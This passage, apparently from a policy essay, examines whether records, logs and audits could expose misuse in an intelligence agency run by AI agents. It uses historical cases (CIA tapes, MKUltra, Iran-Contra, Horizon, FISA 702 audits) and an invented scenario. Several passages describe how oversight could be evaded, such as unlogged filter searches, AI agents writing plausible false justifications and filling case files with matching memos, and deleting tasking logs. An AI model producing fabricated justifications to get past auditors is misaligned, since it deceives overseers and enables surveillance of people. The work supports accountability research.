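Feinstein argued that documents written at the time don't suffer from a decade of forgetting and self-justification. She also pointed out that senior CIA officers had given their side in classified hearings, written answers and the agency's formal response, and that the earlier interviews were available. She said her staff had corrected the one error the CIA's comments exposed, which was in a single bullet point and did not affect the findings. Chambliss and colleagues listed further passages that the majority had softened between versions. For example, because of another misread document, the study had said that the inspector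 general "uncovered" unauthorised techniques against one detainee, when he had only heard disputed allegations of them.

The CIA's response also contained errors, even though it drew on the recollections of officials who had worked in the programme. The agency corrected its own text in December 2014, including its count of inspector general investigations, and Lawfare published the list of corrections. Chambliss and colleagues admitted that the lack of interviews had hampered their analysis too.

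Nearly all of those six million pages were written by human witnesses. Officers in the field described the interrogations in cables. Colleagues questioned in writing whether the methods worked, and the chief of interrogations called one prison a "dungeon". The study therefore shows how much investigators can learn without questioning people who had already put a great deal in writing. If AI agents had done the work, no uneasy officer would have written the email. The agents' own messages might partly make up for that, but no one has shown that they would.

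### The tapes

The study began as an attempt to make up for destroyed records. In 2002 CIA interrogators had videotaped sessions with two detainees, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The CIA Inspector General's *Special Review* (2004) counted 92 tapes, 12 of which showed enhanced interrogation techniques.

The tapes were incomplete even before they were destroyed. The blog emptywheel (2009), which went through the inspector general's review when the government released it, quoted his findings that eleven tapes were blank, two more were blank except for a minute or two, and two were broken. His staff compared the tapes with written logs and cables and found a 21-hour gap in the recordings, during which interrogators had waterboarded a detainee in two sessions. The typed log revealed what the video had missed, even though video looks like better evidence. Neither record alone would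 have shown the gap. The review does not establish whether a person or a fault caused it.

In the autumn of 2005 Senator Carl Levin proposed an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found emails in which CIA lawyers worried about the proposal. John Rizzo, one of the agency's most senior lawyers, wrote on October 31 that it seemed to be gaining support and would bring the agency's interrogation tapes to light. He offered to ask the director again about getting approval to destroy them. A colleague replied that commissions tend to make very broad demands for documents. The Senate voted Levin's proposal down on November 8, and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day. Jay Rockefeller, a former chairman of the committee, wrote in additional views published by the committee that the agency did so against the explicit direction of the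 White House and the director of national intelligence.

The committee learned of the destruction two years later from *The New York Times*, which reported it in December 2007, citing current and former officials. Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, testified a few days later that the agency would have handed over the tapes if the committee had asked for them, but the committee had not known there was anything to ask for until those officials talked to a reporter.

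Hayden also told the committee that the cables were a "more than adequate representation" of the tapes, and offered to let staff read them. When they did, they found descriptions of brutal, round-the-clock interrogation that contradicted his testimony. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, these findings prompted the larger study. The destruction of the tapes, once exposed, therefore led to a far broader investigation than the tapes alone might have. But the staff still had to rely on the cables for what happened in the room, and without the tapes, nobody can check whether the cables left anything out.

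In March 2009, government lawyers disclosed in a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union that the CIA had destroyed 92 tapes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA destroyed 92 tapes of terror suspects*. Durham's investigation ended without charges against any of the programme's supervisors. Even proof that officials had destroyed the tapes, along with emails about why, did not lead to a punishment that might deter others from doing the same.

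### Files that survived in somebody else's office

The CIA had destroyed embarrassing files before. In 1973 Richard Helms, the departing director, ordered the destruction of the records of MKUltra, a CIA programme of research into controlling human behaviour that began in 1953 and included giving LSD to people without their knowledge. When a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the CIA in 1975, it had an earlier inspector general's critical report and the testimony of former officials, several of whom said they remembered little. This was nearly the reverse of the interrogation study, since people were available but most of the files were gone. The committee learned that the programme had existed and roughly what it had done, but could not establish its extent.

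Two years later, a CIA employee searching the archives for a freedom of information request found seven boxes that had escaped the order. They held mostly financial papers, which the agency had stored with its budget records instead of with the project's files. In August 1977 the director, Stansfield Turner, told the Senate that the boxes documented 149 subprojects, and he could identify the universities, hospitals and prisons involved. The vouchers and approvals show who was paid and for what general purpose, and they prompted new hearings. But they contained little about what researchers had done to individual people, and many of the subjects have never been identified.

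Those boxes survived because an accountant kept them for accounting purposes and the officials who wanted the programme forgotten did not think of the accounts, rather than because of good retention policy. An AI-staffed agency would leave similar financial records, such as a supplier's bill for computing time or a charge for querying a commercial database. In the invented case, a bill could show that the agents had used a lot of computing time on one particular evening, but not that they were looking into a legislator's staff.

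In the Iran-Contra affair, investigators used backup tapes to recover many of the emails that officials had deleted. Staff of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had barred the government from arming. As the story broke in November 1986, Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, deleted more than 5,000 of his messages from the White House's internal email system, and his aide Oliver North deleted more than 700 of his. Neither man controlled the backup tapes, which technical staff made routinely in case the system failed. The tapes later became the subject of a lawsuit over who could force the White House to preserve such records.

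The messages gave investigators dates and exact wording that no participant would have volunteered. Witnesses supplied much of what had never been on the computer. North's secretary, Fawn Hall, testified that she had altered documents on his instructions, helped him shred others and carried some out of the building in her clothes. Poindexter admitted tearing up an order Reagan had signed to approve an arms shipment after the fact. He also testified that he had never told the president about the money for the Contras, and the recovered messages could not show whether that was true.

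In the Iran-Contra investigation, Congress gave Oliver North and John Poindexter immunity so that they would testify, which meant that prosecutors could not use their testimony against them. Juries convicted both men, but a federal appeals court overturned the convictions because the televised hearings might have influenced trial witnesses. Once millions of people have heard a witness testify, it is hard to show that a later witness is speaking purely from memory. The backup tapes did not have this problem, because the hearings could not change what a message from 1985 said.

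### When the records were wrong

In all these cases investigators could broadly trust the surviving records. In the Post Office scandal, courts in England and Wales wrongly trusted a computer system over the people who used it. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the sub-postmaster who ran it had to make up the difference. Many could not explain the shortfalls. Over roughly fifteen years, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

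A legal presumption made the convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, anyone using computer evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, which thought it burdensome and of little use. Courts went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not. Sub-postmasters could rebut the presumption in theory, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults, and defendants often had only a firm belief that the figures were wrong.

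Alan Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters eventually sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, had testified about that remote access. Fujitsu's own logs of known errors confirmed many of the bugs. The logs helped to clear the defendants, but they had existed for years while the courts were convicting people, and it took human witnesses to get them properly examined. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

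The presumption remained in force after the convictions were quashed. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing it, and the rule was still in place when the call closed in April. A replacement would have to distinguish a complicated accounting system from the clock on a speed camera, or any routine prosecution could turn into a dispute about software.

The Horizon case shows the risk of treating a tasking log as conclusive. The sub-postmasters knew that they had not taken the money, and hundreds of them said so. If an AI system's log wrongly attributed the order for the file to a junior official, the official could also protest, but there would be no human analyst to confirm the official's account, and the agency would hold all the data needed to test it.

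### A false account from MI5

An official witness for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, misled the courts until an outsider produced contrary evidence. In 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from broadcasting a story about a violent extremist whom MI5 had used as an agent. A senior MI5 officer testified that the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that anyone was an agent. But another officer, trying to persuade the BBC reporter Daniel De Simone to drop the story, had told him that the man was an agent. MI5 repeated the false account in other proceedings, including a case brought by the man's former partner, whom he had attacked.

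The courts had no reason to doubt the officer, and MI5's secrecy meant they could not read its files. But De Simone had taken part in the conversations and kept a record of them. The BBC published the story in February 2025, and MI5 apologised. The officer was speaking for MI5 and had not been on the calls, so the officer's evidence was closer to a summary of the files than to an eyewitness account.

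MI5 then commissioned two investigations, one internal and one led by a former government lawyer, and told the High Court that nobody had meant to mislead it. In July 2025 three senior judges, headed by the Lady Chief Justice, ruled that they could not rely on those conclusions because the investigations had serious procedural flaws. They called for a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees the intelligence services' use of their surveillance powers, and put off deciding whether to begin contempt of court proceedings.

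De Simone was a useful witness because he was outside MI5, which could neither order him to keep quiet nor edit his notes. Staffing an agency with AI would not remove such witnesses as long as the agency still had to deal with people outside it. In the invented case, the agency had no such dealings because its AI agents took everything they needed from databases.

### The cases that nobody can count

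These few episodes come from two countries and are famous because the truth came out, so they cannot supply the probabilities in the earlier arithmetic. Estimating how often records survive an order to destroy them would require a count of all such orders, including those that never became public because an official deleted the file and its backups and everyone who knew stayed silent.

Survivorship bias probably makes records look more durable than they are. The MKUltra financial records survived because someone overlooked them. If they had been destroyed under the 1973 order with the other MKUltra files, nobody would now know how many subprojects there were. The Iran-Contra messages survived because two officials did not understand their email system. Later officials have had decades to learn from both mistakes. The same bias makes witnesses look braver than they are, as it does in the legal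 scholars' list of scandals.

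## What audits of surveillance logs have caught and missed

Audits are a better guide than famous cases to how often records expose misuse, because auditors review records whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Intelligence databases have logged their users' activity for years, and the best-documented American example is the FBI's use of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The collection includes messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and FBI employees can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address.

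### From search to audit

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how FBI employees search Section 702 data. The system leaves this data out by default, so an employee must first choose to include it and then state whether the search term belongs to an American. If it does, the employee enters the facts that make the search likely to produce foreign intelligence, the name of the lawyer who approved it and the date of approval. The FBI must keep the search term, the date, the employee's identity and the written reason. Searches for elected officials, candidates or journalists also need the deputy director's approval.

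Each week, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division start reviewing the previous week's searches for information about Americans. Reviewers used to see only a fraction of these searches, but a 2024 law required the department to audit all of them. An audit office inside the FBI also reviews them. The division reports violations to Congress and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme and mostly works in secret.

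Even with a detailed log and a full review, the auditors also use human witnesses. They contact the employee who ran a search, and some FBI staff complain of "audit fatigue" from answering similar questions from two sets of auditors.

### The yearly counts

The government publishes an annual count of the FBI's searches for Americans' data under FISA 702. The inspector general reproduced the figures up to 2024, and Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 figure, which comes from an FBI letter to Congress.

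| Year to November | Reported searches for Americans | What affected the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Systems included Section 702 data by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Large batches of searches in one cyber investigation |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Systems now excluded the data by default |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Further limits on batch searches late in the year |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers had to approve every search from April; some searches went uncounted |
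| 2025 | 7,413 | Some searches went uncounted early in the year |

The count of searches depends heavily on how the FBI set up its software. Until mid-2021, an employee who searched several databases at once also searched Section 702 data unless they opted out, and many searched it without knowing. Much of the fall in the count came after the FBI reversed that default. The counting method has also changed. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the FBI originally reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021. The newer figures leave out repeat searches and approximate the number of Americans the FBI searched for.

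### What the reviewers found

For several years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, reviewers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, often made by employees who misunderstood the rules. In October 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures did not meet the legal duty to keep records of the terms used to search for information about Americans (FISC 2018). Unlike the CIA and the NSA, the FBI also didn't require employees to write down their reasons for searching, which made the reviewers' work harder.

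In 2019 the FBI began asking employees to give a reason for their searches, but they could pick one from a menu. In 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI then made employees type their own explanation. The FBI had also reported that over three months its employees made no searches for Americans purely to find evidence of a crime, a claim the judge said "strains credulity".

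The reviews exposed serious misuse. FBI employees had run a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and had searched for members of Congress and for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. In 2021 reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, and over 90% of the labelling errors they found that year were Americans labelled as foreigners. The inspector general credits oversight with exposing the FBI's past problems. No single witness could have described tens of thousands of errors spread across the bureau's field offices.

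The FBI's own audit office found that compliance rose from 82% before the 2021 reforms to 96% afterwards. For the year from April 2024, the National Security Division examined 9,089 searches for Americans and found 127 improper, a compliance rate of 98.6%. In 68 of the 127, the search itself did not meet the legal standard. Typing errors explained 37 of these. In 13 others the employee had failed to narrow the search properly, and in the remaining 18 the employee lacked enough facts to justify it. Most of the other violations involved missing approvals.

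The inspector general's staff relied on the division's decisions about individual searches instead of making their own, and warned that one good year could not show that the problems were over. PCLOB, the federal board that reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy, also found in 2026 that FBI auditing had become more thorough.

A fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives a compliance rate of 98.9%, but only for searches that the FBI had identified as being for Americans and the division had reviewed. An audit can miss misuse that was never logged, that nobody reviewed, or that was logged with a false reason the reviewer could not detect. A rate calculated this way leaves out the first two kinds and counts the third as compliant.

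### Searches missing from the log

In August 2024 the National Security Division learned of a filter in the FBI's main system for Section 702 data. The filter let an employee who had retrieved a foreign target's messages open a list of the people in contact with that target, select an American and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat these lookups as searches, so it did not count them or send them to the auditors. The division acknowledged that employees probably did not get a lawyer's approval or write down a reason for them. According to Just Security, the division took several months to decide whether the lookups were searches, and the FBI disabled the filter in early 2025.

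The division told the court it had no access to historical data that would show whether the filter searches had been proper. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center and a critic of Section 702, testified to Congress in January that the number of these searches and their violation rate remain unknown. The auditors had reviewed every search the FBI labelled as being for an American, but this did not help them assess the filter searches, which the FBI did not consider searches.

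If employees had made 1,000 filter searches during the inspector general's review year, all without the required approval, adding them to the 9,089 logged searches would lower the compliance rate from 98.6% to about 89%. Adding 9,000 such searches instead would lower it to about 50%. The 1,000 and 9,000 figures are hypothetical, and no published evidence shows which is closer to the actual number.

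The disagreement is partly about what counts as a search. One could argue that an employee who filters results is only sorting messages that an earlier, properly logged search had retrieved. Critics reply that picking an American from a list uses that person's identity to find their messages, which is what the rules were meant to control. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, relying on *The New York Times*, reports that the surveillance court agreed with the critics in a ruling of March 17, 2026. The court reportedly treated narrowing results to one American's messages as a search for that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters.

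The ruling is secret, so it is unclear what the agencies have to change (The American Prospect, 2026). Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, writes that the CIA and the NSA also used such filters without logging the searches. He contrasts this with FBI director Kash Patel's claim that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant". The Justice Department is reportedly appealing.

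Designers of a tasking log for AI agents would similarly have to decide what counts as an event. An agent that has lawfully loaded a foreign target's messages might sort them by sender, summarise one American's messages and pass the summary to another agent without running a new database search. If the log recorded only database searches, an auditor would see only the original, lawful search.

### The law in late 2026

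Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, the day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection has continued because the law allows it until the court's existing yearly approval runs out in March 2027, as Shutt explains in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. The court gave this approval in the same March ruling that criticised the filters.

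The law gave the government until September 13 to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. It did neither, and EPIC has sued for the text. Congress is therefore debating whether to renew the programme while the public cannot read the court's latest account of how agencies misused it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on November 20 that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted a vote before the newly elected Congress takes office.

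The full audit was also temporary. The 2024 law required the Justice Department to review every search for an American only until April 20, 2026, at the latest, although the inspector general recommended that the division keep doing it. A House bill would have added a monthly review of every such search by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

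### What the NSA could not reconstruct

The NSA had a more basic problem with missing records after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Snowden was a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, which gave him unusually wide access to the agency's files. That December, *The New York Times* reported that officials thought they might never know everything he had taken, partly because his workplace in Hawaii lacked up-to-date software that the NSA used elsewhere to monitor where employees went on its network.

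Investigators could reconstruct much of what Snowden had opened or searched, but had more trouble determining what he had copied and taken. Officials put the total at about 1.7 million documents, and the House Intelligence Committee later said he had removed more than 1.5 million. In 2014 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said Snowden had apparently been unable to download much of what he had looked at. Snowden told *Wired* that year that he had left traces to help the agency distinguish what he had copied from what he had only viewed, and that it had missed them. The public learned his name from Snowden himself, not from a log, a few days after the first newspaper stories.

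Civilian agencies have had trouble with much simpler logging. When foreign hackers broke into federal networks in 2020 through software made by SolarWinds, investigators lacked many of the logs they needed. In August 2021 the White House budget office gave agencies two years to reach its highest tier for recording, storing and sharing computer events. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that only three of the 23 civilian agencies it examined had met the requirement by the deadline. Three more had reached the basic tier, and the other 17 ranked as "not effective" on the budget office's scale. The agencies cited staff shortages and technical difficulties.

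Those figures are almost three years old, and they exclude the CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Secret agencies may keep better logs because they worry more about spies. But the requirement covered only ordinary records, such as sign-ins and network traffic, and came with a deadline and outside inspection. An order to log the wording and authority of every instruction to an AI system would be harder to carry out.

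### Entries that go unread

An unread log can deter employees who don't know that nobody reads it, but it cannot lead to an inquiry. In 2023 the surveillance court observed that reviewers saw only a fraction of the FBI's searches, so serious violations could have gone unnoticed. Reviewing every search for an American removed much of that problem, but it depended on employees labelling searches correctly, because those labelled as being for foreigners still got only a partial review.

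In one set of these reviews, covering 18 field offices and a headquarters division, the National Security Division examined 10,667 searches labelled as foreign. It found that 64 were actually for Americans, and that employees had run 57 of those without the required approval. Many such errors are honest mistakes. One employee using outdated guidance ran 37 of the 66 mislabelled searches that the division found across its reviews that year. But someone who wanted to avoid the full audit could also mislabel searches on purpose.

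Reading every entry also takes people. When the inspector general examined the FBI's internal audit unit for national security, it had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. A hiring freeze in January 2025 blocked candidates the unit had already chosen, and the FBI later abolished the post of the assistant director who led the office. AI could help with the volume by flagging unusual searches at any hour. But someone would still have to decide which flags to follow up, and an agency staffed by AI would produce far more entries than a few thousand a year.

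Closer review of search logs can also discourage proper searches. FBI and Justice Department officials worried that employees were missing threats because they were running too few searches. They blamed the paperwork, the repeated questions and the fear of punishment, which some employees called "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who ran searches admitted to being reluctant, and nobody has analysed the cause of the decline in searches. Paperwork would presumably not deter AI agents, so an overseer could demand a reason for every step they take.

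### When the stated reason is false

An employee's false reason for a search may look the same as an honest one. Reviewers can compare it with the case file and ask questions, but the agency under review writes the file. In the invented case, the agency head could enter "possible foreign recruitment of a legislative aide" for each search. An AI agent could write a plausible paragraph of supporting facts for every staffer and fill the case file with matching memos.

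The FBI planned to launch software called Query Assistant in August 2025. It rates the risk that a proposed search breaks the rules and explains what may be wrong with the search. The developers were also considering machine learning to help employees word their justifications. These tools should reduce careless violations, which make up most of those auditors find, but they would also let a dishonest employee practice writing a justification that passes.

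Congress requires the FBI to promptly notify a member, and congressional leaders, if the bureau searches Section 702 data for that member by name. The FBI reported no such searches in the inspector general's review year. A search for the member's staff would not trigger the notice. The FBI director can also withhold the notice if it would impede an investigation, so in a similar case the person under suspicion could decide whether the member found out.

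The NSA's cases of deliberate misuse give some idea of how false or missing reasons come to light. George Ellard, the agency's inspector general, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley in September 2013 that the NSA had confirmed 12 cases of intentional misuse of its surveillance powers since the start of 2003. Many involved employees spying on partners or former partners.

Log reviews exposed at least two of the 12 cases. In 2005, on his first day with access to the system, a serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, an American. An audit found the searches four days later. In 2009, a log review caught another serviceman who had searched for his wife's communications.

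In at least three other cases, the employee disclosed the misuse. One woman told NSA security that she had targeted a foreign number she found in her husband's phone. Another woman said during an investigation of something else that she had targeted her foreign boyfriend. A man who was due to take a lie detector test in 2011 admitted that he had looked up his girlfriend's number seven years earlier. Officials told *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2013 that employees had reported most of the known cases themselves, and that lie detector tests could prompt such admissions.

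The longest-running of these cases came to light when a foreign woman who worked for the US government told a colleague she suspected that an NSA employee, with whom she was in a relationship, was listening to her calls. The colleague reported it, and investigators found that the employee had targeted the phone numbers of nine foreign women between about 1998 and 2003. His targeting went undetected for about five years, either because nobody checked it or because the numbers looked like those of any other foreign targets.

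Log reviews caught crude misuse quickly, but they missed other cases for years, until the people responsible confessed. An AI-staffed agency would lose most of these confessions because it would have few human employees. It could still give the agency head a polygraph test, but it would be testing one person instead of thousands, and the head is probably the person most able to refuse.

### Misuse that has no count

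Twelve cases in more than ten years is a tiny number for an agency with tens of thousands of employees. Misuse may be very rare at the NSA, or the agency may detect little of it. A compliance rate of 98.6% is ambiguous in the same way, because it is the share of reviewed searches in which the reviewers found nothing wrong.

Self-reporting by employees has a similar weakness. GAO (2026) found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations in "assessments", preliminary inquiries that agents can open without specific evidence of wrongdoing. The FBI acknowledged that this probably produces an undercount, but it had not looked into whether other tools could find the unreported violations.

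Overseers could estimate some of what auditors miss by having two teams check the same searches independently. If one team finds 100 violations, the other finds 80, and 60 appear on both lists, the second team has caught 60% of what the first team found. If it also catches 60% of all violations, the total is 80 ÷ 0.6, or about 133. The two teams together have found 120, so about 13 remain undetected.

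Two sets of auditors already review the FBI's searches, but they share worksheets, and the inspector general found it hard to tell which of them had identified a given violation. Their results therefore can't be used for this calculation. Even two independent teams would tend to miss the same well-written lies, so the estimate would be too low for the misuse that matters most. An overseer could test for this by secretly planting searches with false reasons and counting how many the auditors catch, though the result would apply only to lies like the ones planted.

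## What retention law requires, and who can enforce it

The Justice Department's lawyers could audit the FBI's searches because surveillance rules require the bureau to keep a record of each one. Most of an agency's other work, with or without AI, falls under the more general Federal Records Act of 1950, which applies to the CIA and the NSA as well as to civilian departments. An intelligence agency that deletes the log of an AI session may be breaking this law, depending on whether the log counts as a record.

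### From creation to lawful destruction

The Act first requires agencies to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions, policies and essential transactions, so an agency head can't comply by writing nothing down. This includes important decisions that officials reach in conversation. If the agency head in the invented case gave part of the order aloud, someone should have written it down, but no other official was there to do so.

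Under the Act, information in any format is a federal record if it meets two conditions. The agency must have made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the agency did or for the information it contains. The head of each agency, who in the invented case gave the order, can define how far documents are appropriate for preservation, as Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025).

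An agency can destroy a record only under a retention schedule that the National Archives has approved. The Archives, headed by the Archivist of the United States, stores the government's permanent records and sets rules for the rest. Some schedules cover one agency's files, and the General Records Schedules cover records that every agency has, such as contracts and payroll. The National Archives' *Annual Federal Records Management Reminders* (2026) told agencies to make sure that an approved schedule covers every record they create or maintain. If no schedule covers a record, the agency has to keep it until one does. A separate criminal law punishes wilful destruction of government records with up to three years in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

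These protections cover only material that meets the definition of a record. An agency may delete a non-record whenever it likes without asking the Archives, so protection for the material its AI systems produce depends largely on how the agency classifies it.

### The August 2026 guidance on AI

By May 2026 the government had more than 3.4 million AI users, according to an official quoted in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. That August the National Archives issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes one depends on what the agency does with it afterwards, for example whether officials rely on it for a decision, circulate it, or bring it into the agency's own systems. Each agency has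 "principal responsibility" for deciding, and it may ask the Archives for advice.

The Archives gives the example of an employee who asks an AI system some early questions for a policy paper and leaves the audit trail on in case she wants to look back. She then changes topic and never uses or shares the answers. Her questions and the answers are probably not records. In another example, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform, and its security department suspects an employee of misusing the platform. When the department copies that employee's trail and uses it in an investigation, the copy becomes a record.

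Under this approach, an investigation makes an AI system's audit trail a record; the system's retaining it does not. The investigation may start two years later, and until then the agency has no general duty under the guidance to keep the trail. The Archives also notes that some products let users turn the audit trail on or off, but it doesn't tell agencies to keep it on.

Agencies have good reasons not to keep everything. Millions of employees produce a huge number of half-formed questions, many containing personal information, and the Act is itself meant to prevent unnecessary records. Officials have always been free to throw away rough notes they never showed to anyone, and the Archives treats a casual prompt in much the same way.

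An instruction to an AI agent is more like an order to a subordinate than a rough note, because the agent carries it out. The Archives lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. In all five, a person asks for some text and then decides what to do with it. The list doesn't include agents that search databases and pass work to one another, although the Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

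Software is a record if the agency wrote it, paid a contractor to write it, or changed a commercial product so much that the code is unique. An ordinary commercial model such as ChatGPT or Gemini is not a record, so the Act doesn't require an agency to keep the version it used on a given day, even though an investigator might later want to test it. Information on an outside company's platform isn't necessarily in the agency's legal possession unless the agency downloads or otherwise captures it and uses it officially.

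Even material that qualifies as a record may not be kept for long. The Archives calls a record "transitory" if the agency needs it for less than 180 days and has no legal or financial obligation to keep it. The agency can destroy it as soon as it is no longer needed. An "intermediary" record is used to make a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later one exists.

### What would have to survive in the invented case

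The table applies the guidance to the evening when the agency head's AI agents compiled the file on the legislator's staff.

| Item | Likely status | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The thirty-page file | Record, kept as long as similar reports | Whether the agency saved it and used it for official business |
| The typed order | Record if the agency saved it | Whether it was official, and whether it counts as intermediary |
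| Drafts and messages between agents | Non-records or intermediary records | Whether passing work between agents counts as circulating it |
| An agent's objection to the task | Uncertain | Whether the agency acted on it |
| The AI system's audit trail | Non-record until the agency uses it officially | Whether an inquiry begins before deletion |
| The databases' access logs | Record if the agency captures and uses them | Which schedule applies |
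| The model | Non-record if commercial and largely unmodified | How much the agency changed it |
| The supplier's bill | Record | Little doubt |

Payment records are the most likely to survive, because agencies generally have to keep them, along with contract records, for six years after the final payment. An investigator might find them after the records of the work itself are gone, as happened with MKUltra. Some access logs could last as long. For systems that need special accountability, the general schedule requires agencies to keep access records for six years after a password change or the closing of the account. For other systems, an agency can destroy such logs once it no longer needs them for business.

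The typed order is the hardest item to classify. The agency's lawyers could argue that it was only an input to the thirty pages, so the agency was free to destroy it once the file existed. The inspector general could reply that the order was the decision, and that the Act requires agencies to document decisions. The inspector general's argument seems stronger, since the finished file might not show who asked for it or why, but it would come two years after the order was deleted.

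The agency head might claim that the file was private reading and served no official purpose. That claim would probably fail, because the agents used government powers and government data to compile the file, and making it would amount to admitting misuse. The agency head would do better to call the file official, classify it, and apply the shortest retention schedule available.

Under the guidance, whether a working paper counts as a record often depends on whether one employee has shared it with another. In a human-staffed agency, the analyst's draft would go to the editor and the lawyer, which would make it much more likely to count as a record. When AI agents pass the same draft among themselves, no employee other than the agency head has to see it. AI staffing therefore removes some of the events that turn working papers into records, as well as the people who could have remembered those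 events.

An agency could avoid most of these uncertainties by declaring every tasking log a record as soon as the system creates it and asking the Archives to approve a fixed retention period. Nothing in the guidance prevents this. The Archives is also considering changes to its general schedules, but the gaps it names concern AI policy documents and training data rather than logs of instructions.

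### Why enforcement leads back to the executive branch

The Archivist can't seize an agency's records or sue it. An agency head who learns that someone has unlawfully destroyed records, or threatens to, must notify the Archivist. If someone has removed records from the agency, the head must also ask the attorney general to recover them. When an agency head fails to act, or appears to be involved, the Archivist must ask the attorney general to step in and must tell Congress about the request. The attorney general can decline. The agency head, the Archivist and the attorney general all work for the president, and the Archivist may never learn of a deletion that the agency head doesn't report.

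Private groups have tried to enforce retention law themselves. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), journalists wanted notes of Henry Kissinger's phone calls, which his secretaries had typed while he was in government. Kissinger had taken the notes from the State Department and given them to the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court ruled that private parties could not sue under the Federal Records Act to get them back. It also ruled that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request agency documents, did not require the department to retrieve papers it no longer held.

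*Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the lawsuit over the Iran-Contra backup tapes, produced a partial exception. A federal appeals court held that private groups could challenge an agency's recordkeeping rules as inadequate. They could also sue if an agency head or the Archivist failed to ask the attorney general for help when the law required it. But they could not sue over an official's destruction of particular records in breach of adequate rules. Under this ruling, a group might challenge a policy of deleting every AI log, but it could not sue over the deletion of a single log that incriminated the agency head.

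A later appeals court decision in the Armstrong litigation, from 1993, offers some help with AI logs. The court held that agencies could not simply print their emails and delete the electronic versions, because a printout might omit who had received a message and when. By the same reasoning, an agency that kept the thirty pages and deleted the order behind them would discard information that the file didn't contain.

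Courts can also look at an agency's unwritten practices, as Boasberg explained when he reviewed earlier cases. In 2018, he had allowed a suit against the Environmental Protection Agency to proceed because it alleged that staff were told not to write down important matters or take notes in meetings. Another judge acted against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention over its practice of deleting junior employees' email accounts thirty days after they left. But Boasberg rejected a similar claim against the State Department that rested on a few isolated incidents.

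This distinction between a practice and an isolated incident suits agencies with thousands of employees. In an AI-staffed agency, the agency head and a few others might give all the instructions, so one person's deletions could erase much of the record of what the agency had done. A court that counted the people involved might still treat those deletions as an isolated incident.

### The browser-history ruling

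In *Cause of Action Institute v. OMB* (2021), the same appeals court considered a log that software makes automatically. A transparency group had requested the web browsing histories of senior officials at the White House budget office and the Agriculture Department under FOIA. The court ruled that the histories were not "agency records" because the agencies did not have the required control over them. Officials could delete their own histories, and the agencies had neither relied on the histories nor made them part of their filing systems.

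FOIA defines records differently from the Federal Records Act, so the case doesn't decide whether an AI log is a federal record. But the tests are similar, since the Archives also considers control, reliance and integration into agency systems. An AI session history that the user can delete looks a lot like a browser history, while a mandatory tasking log would look much less like one, because the agency would control it and have a stated reason for keeping it.

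### The Signal messages

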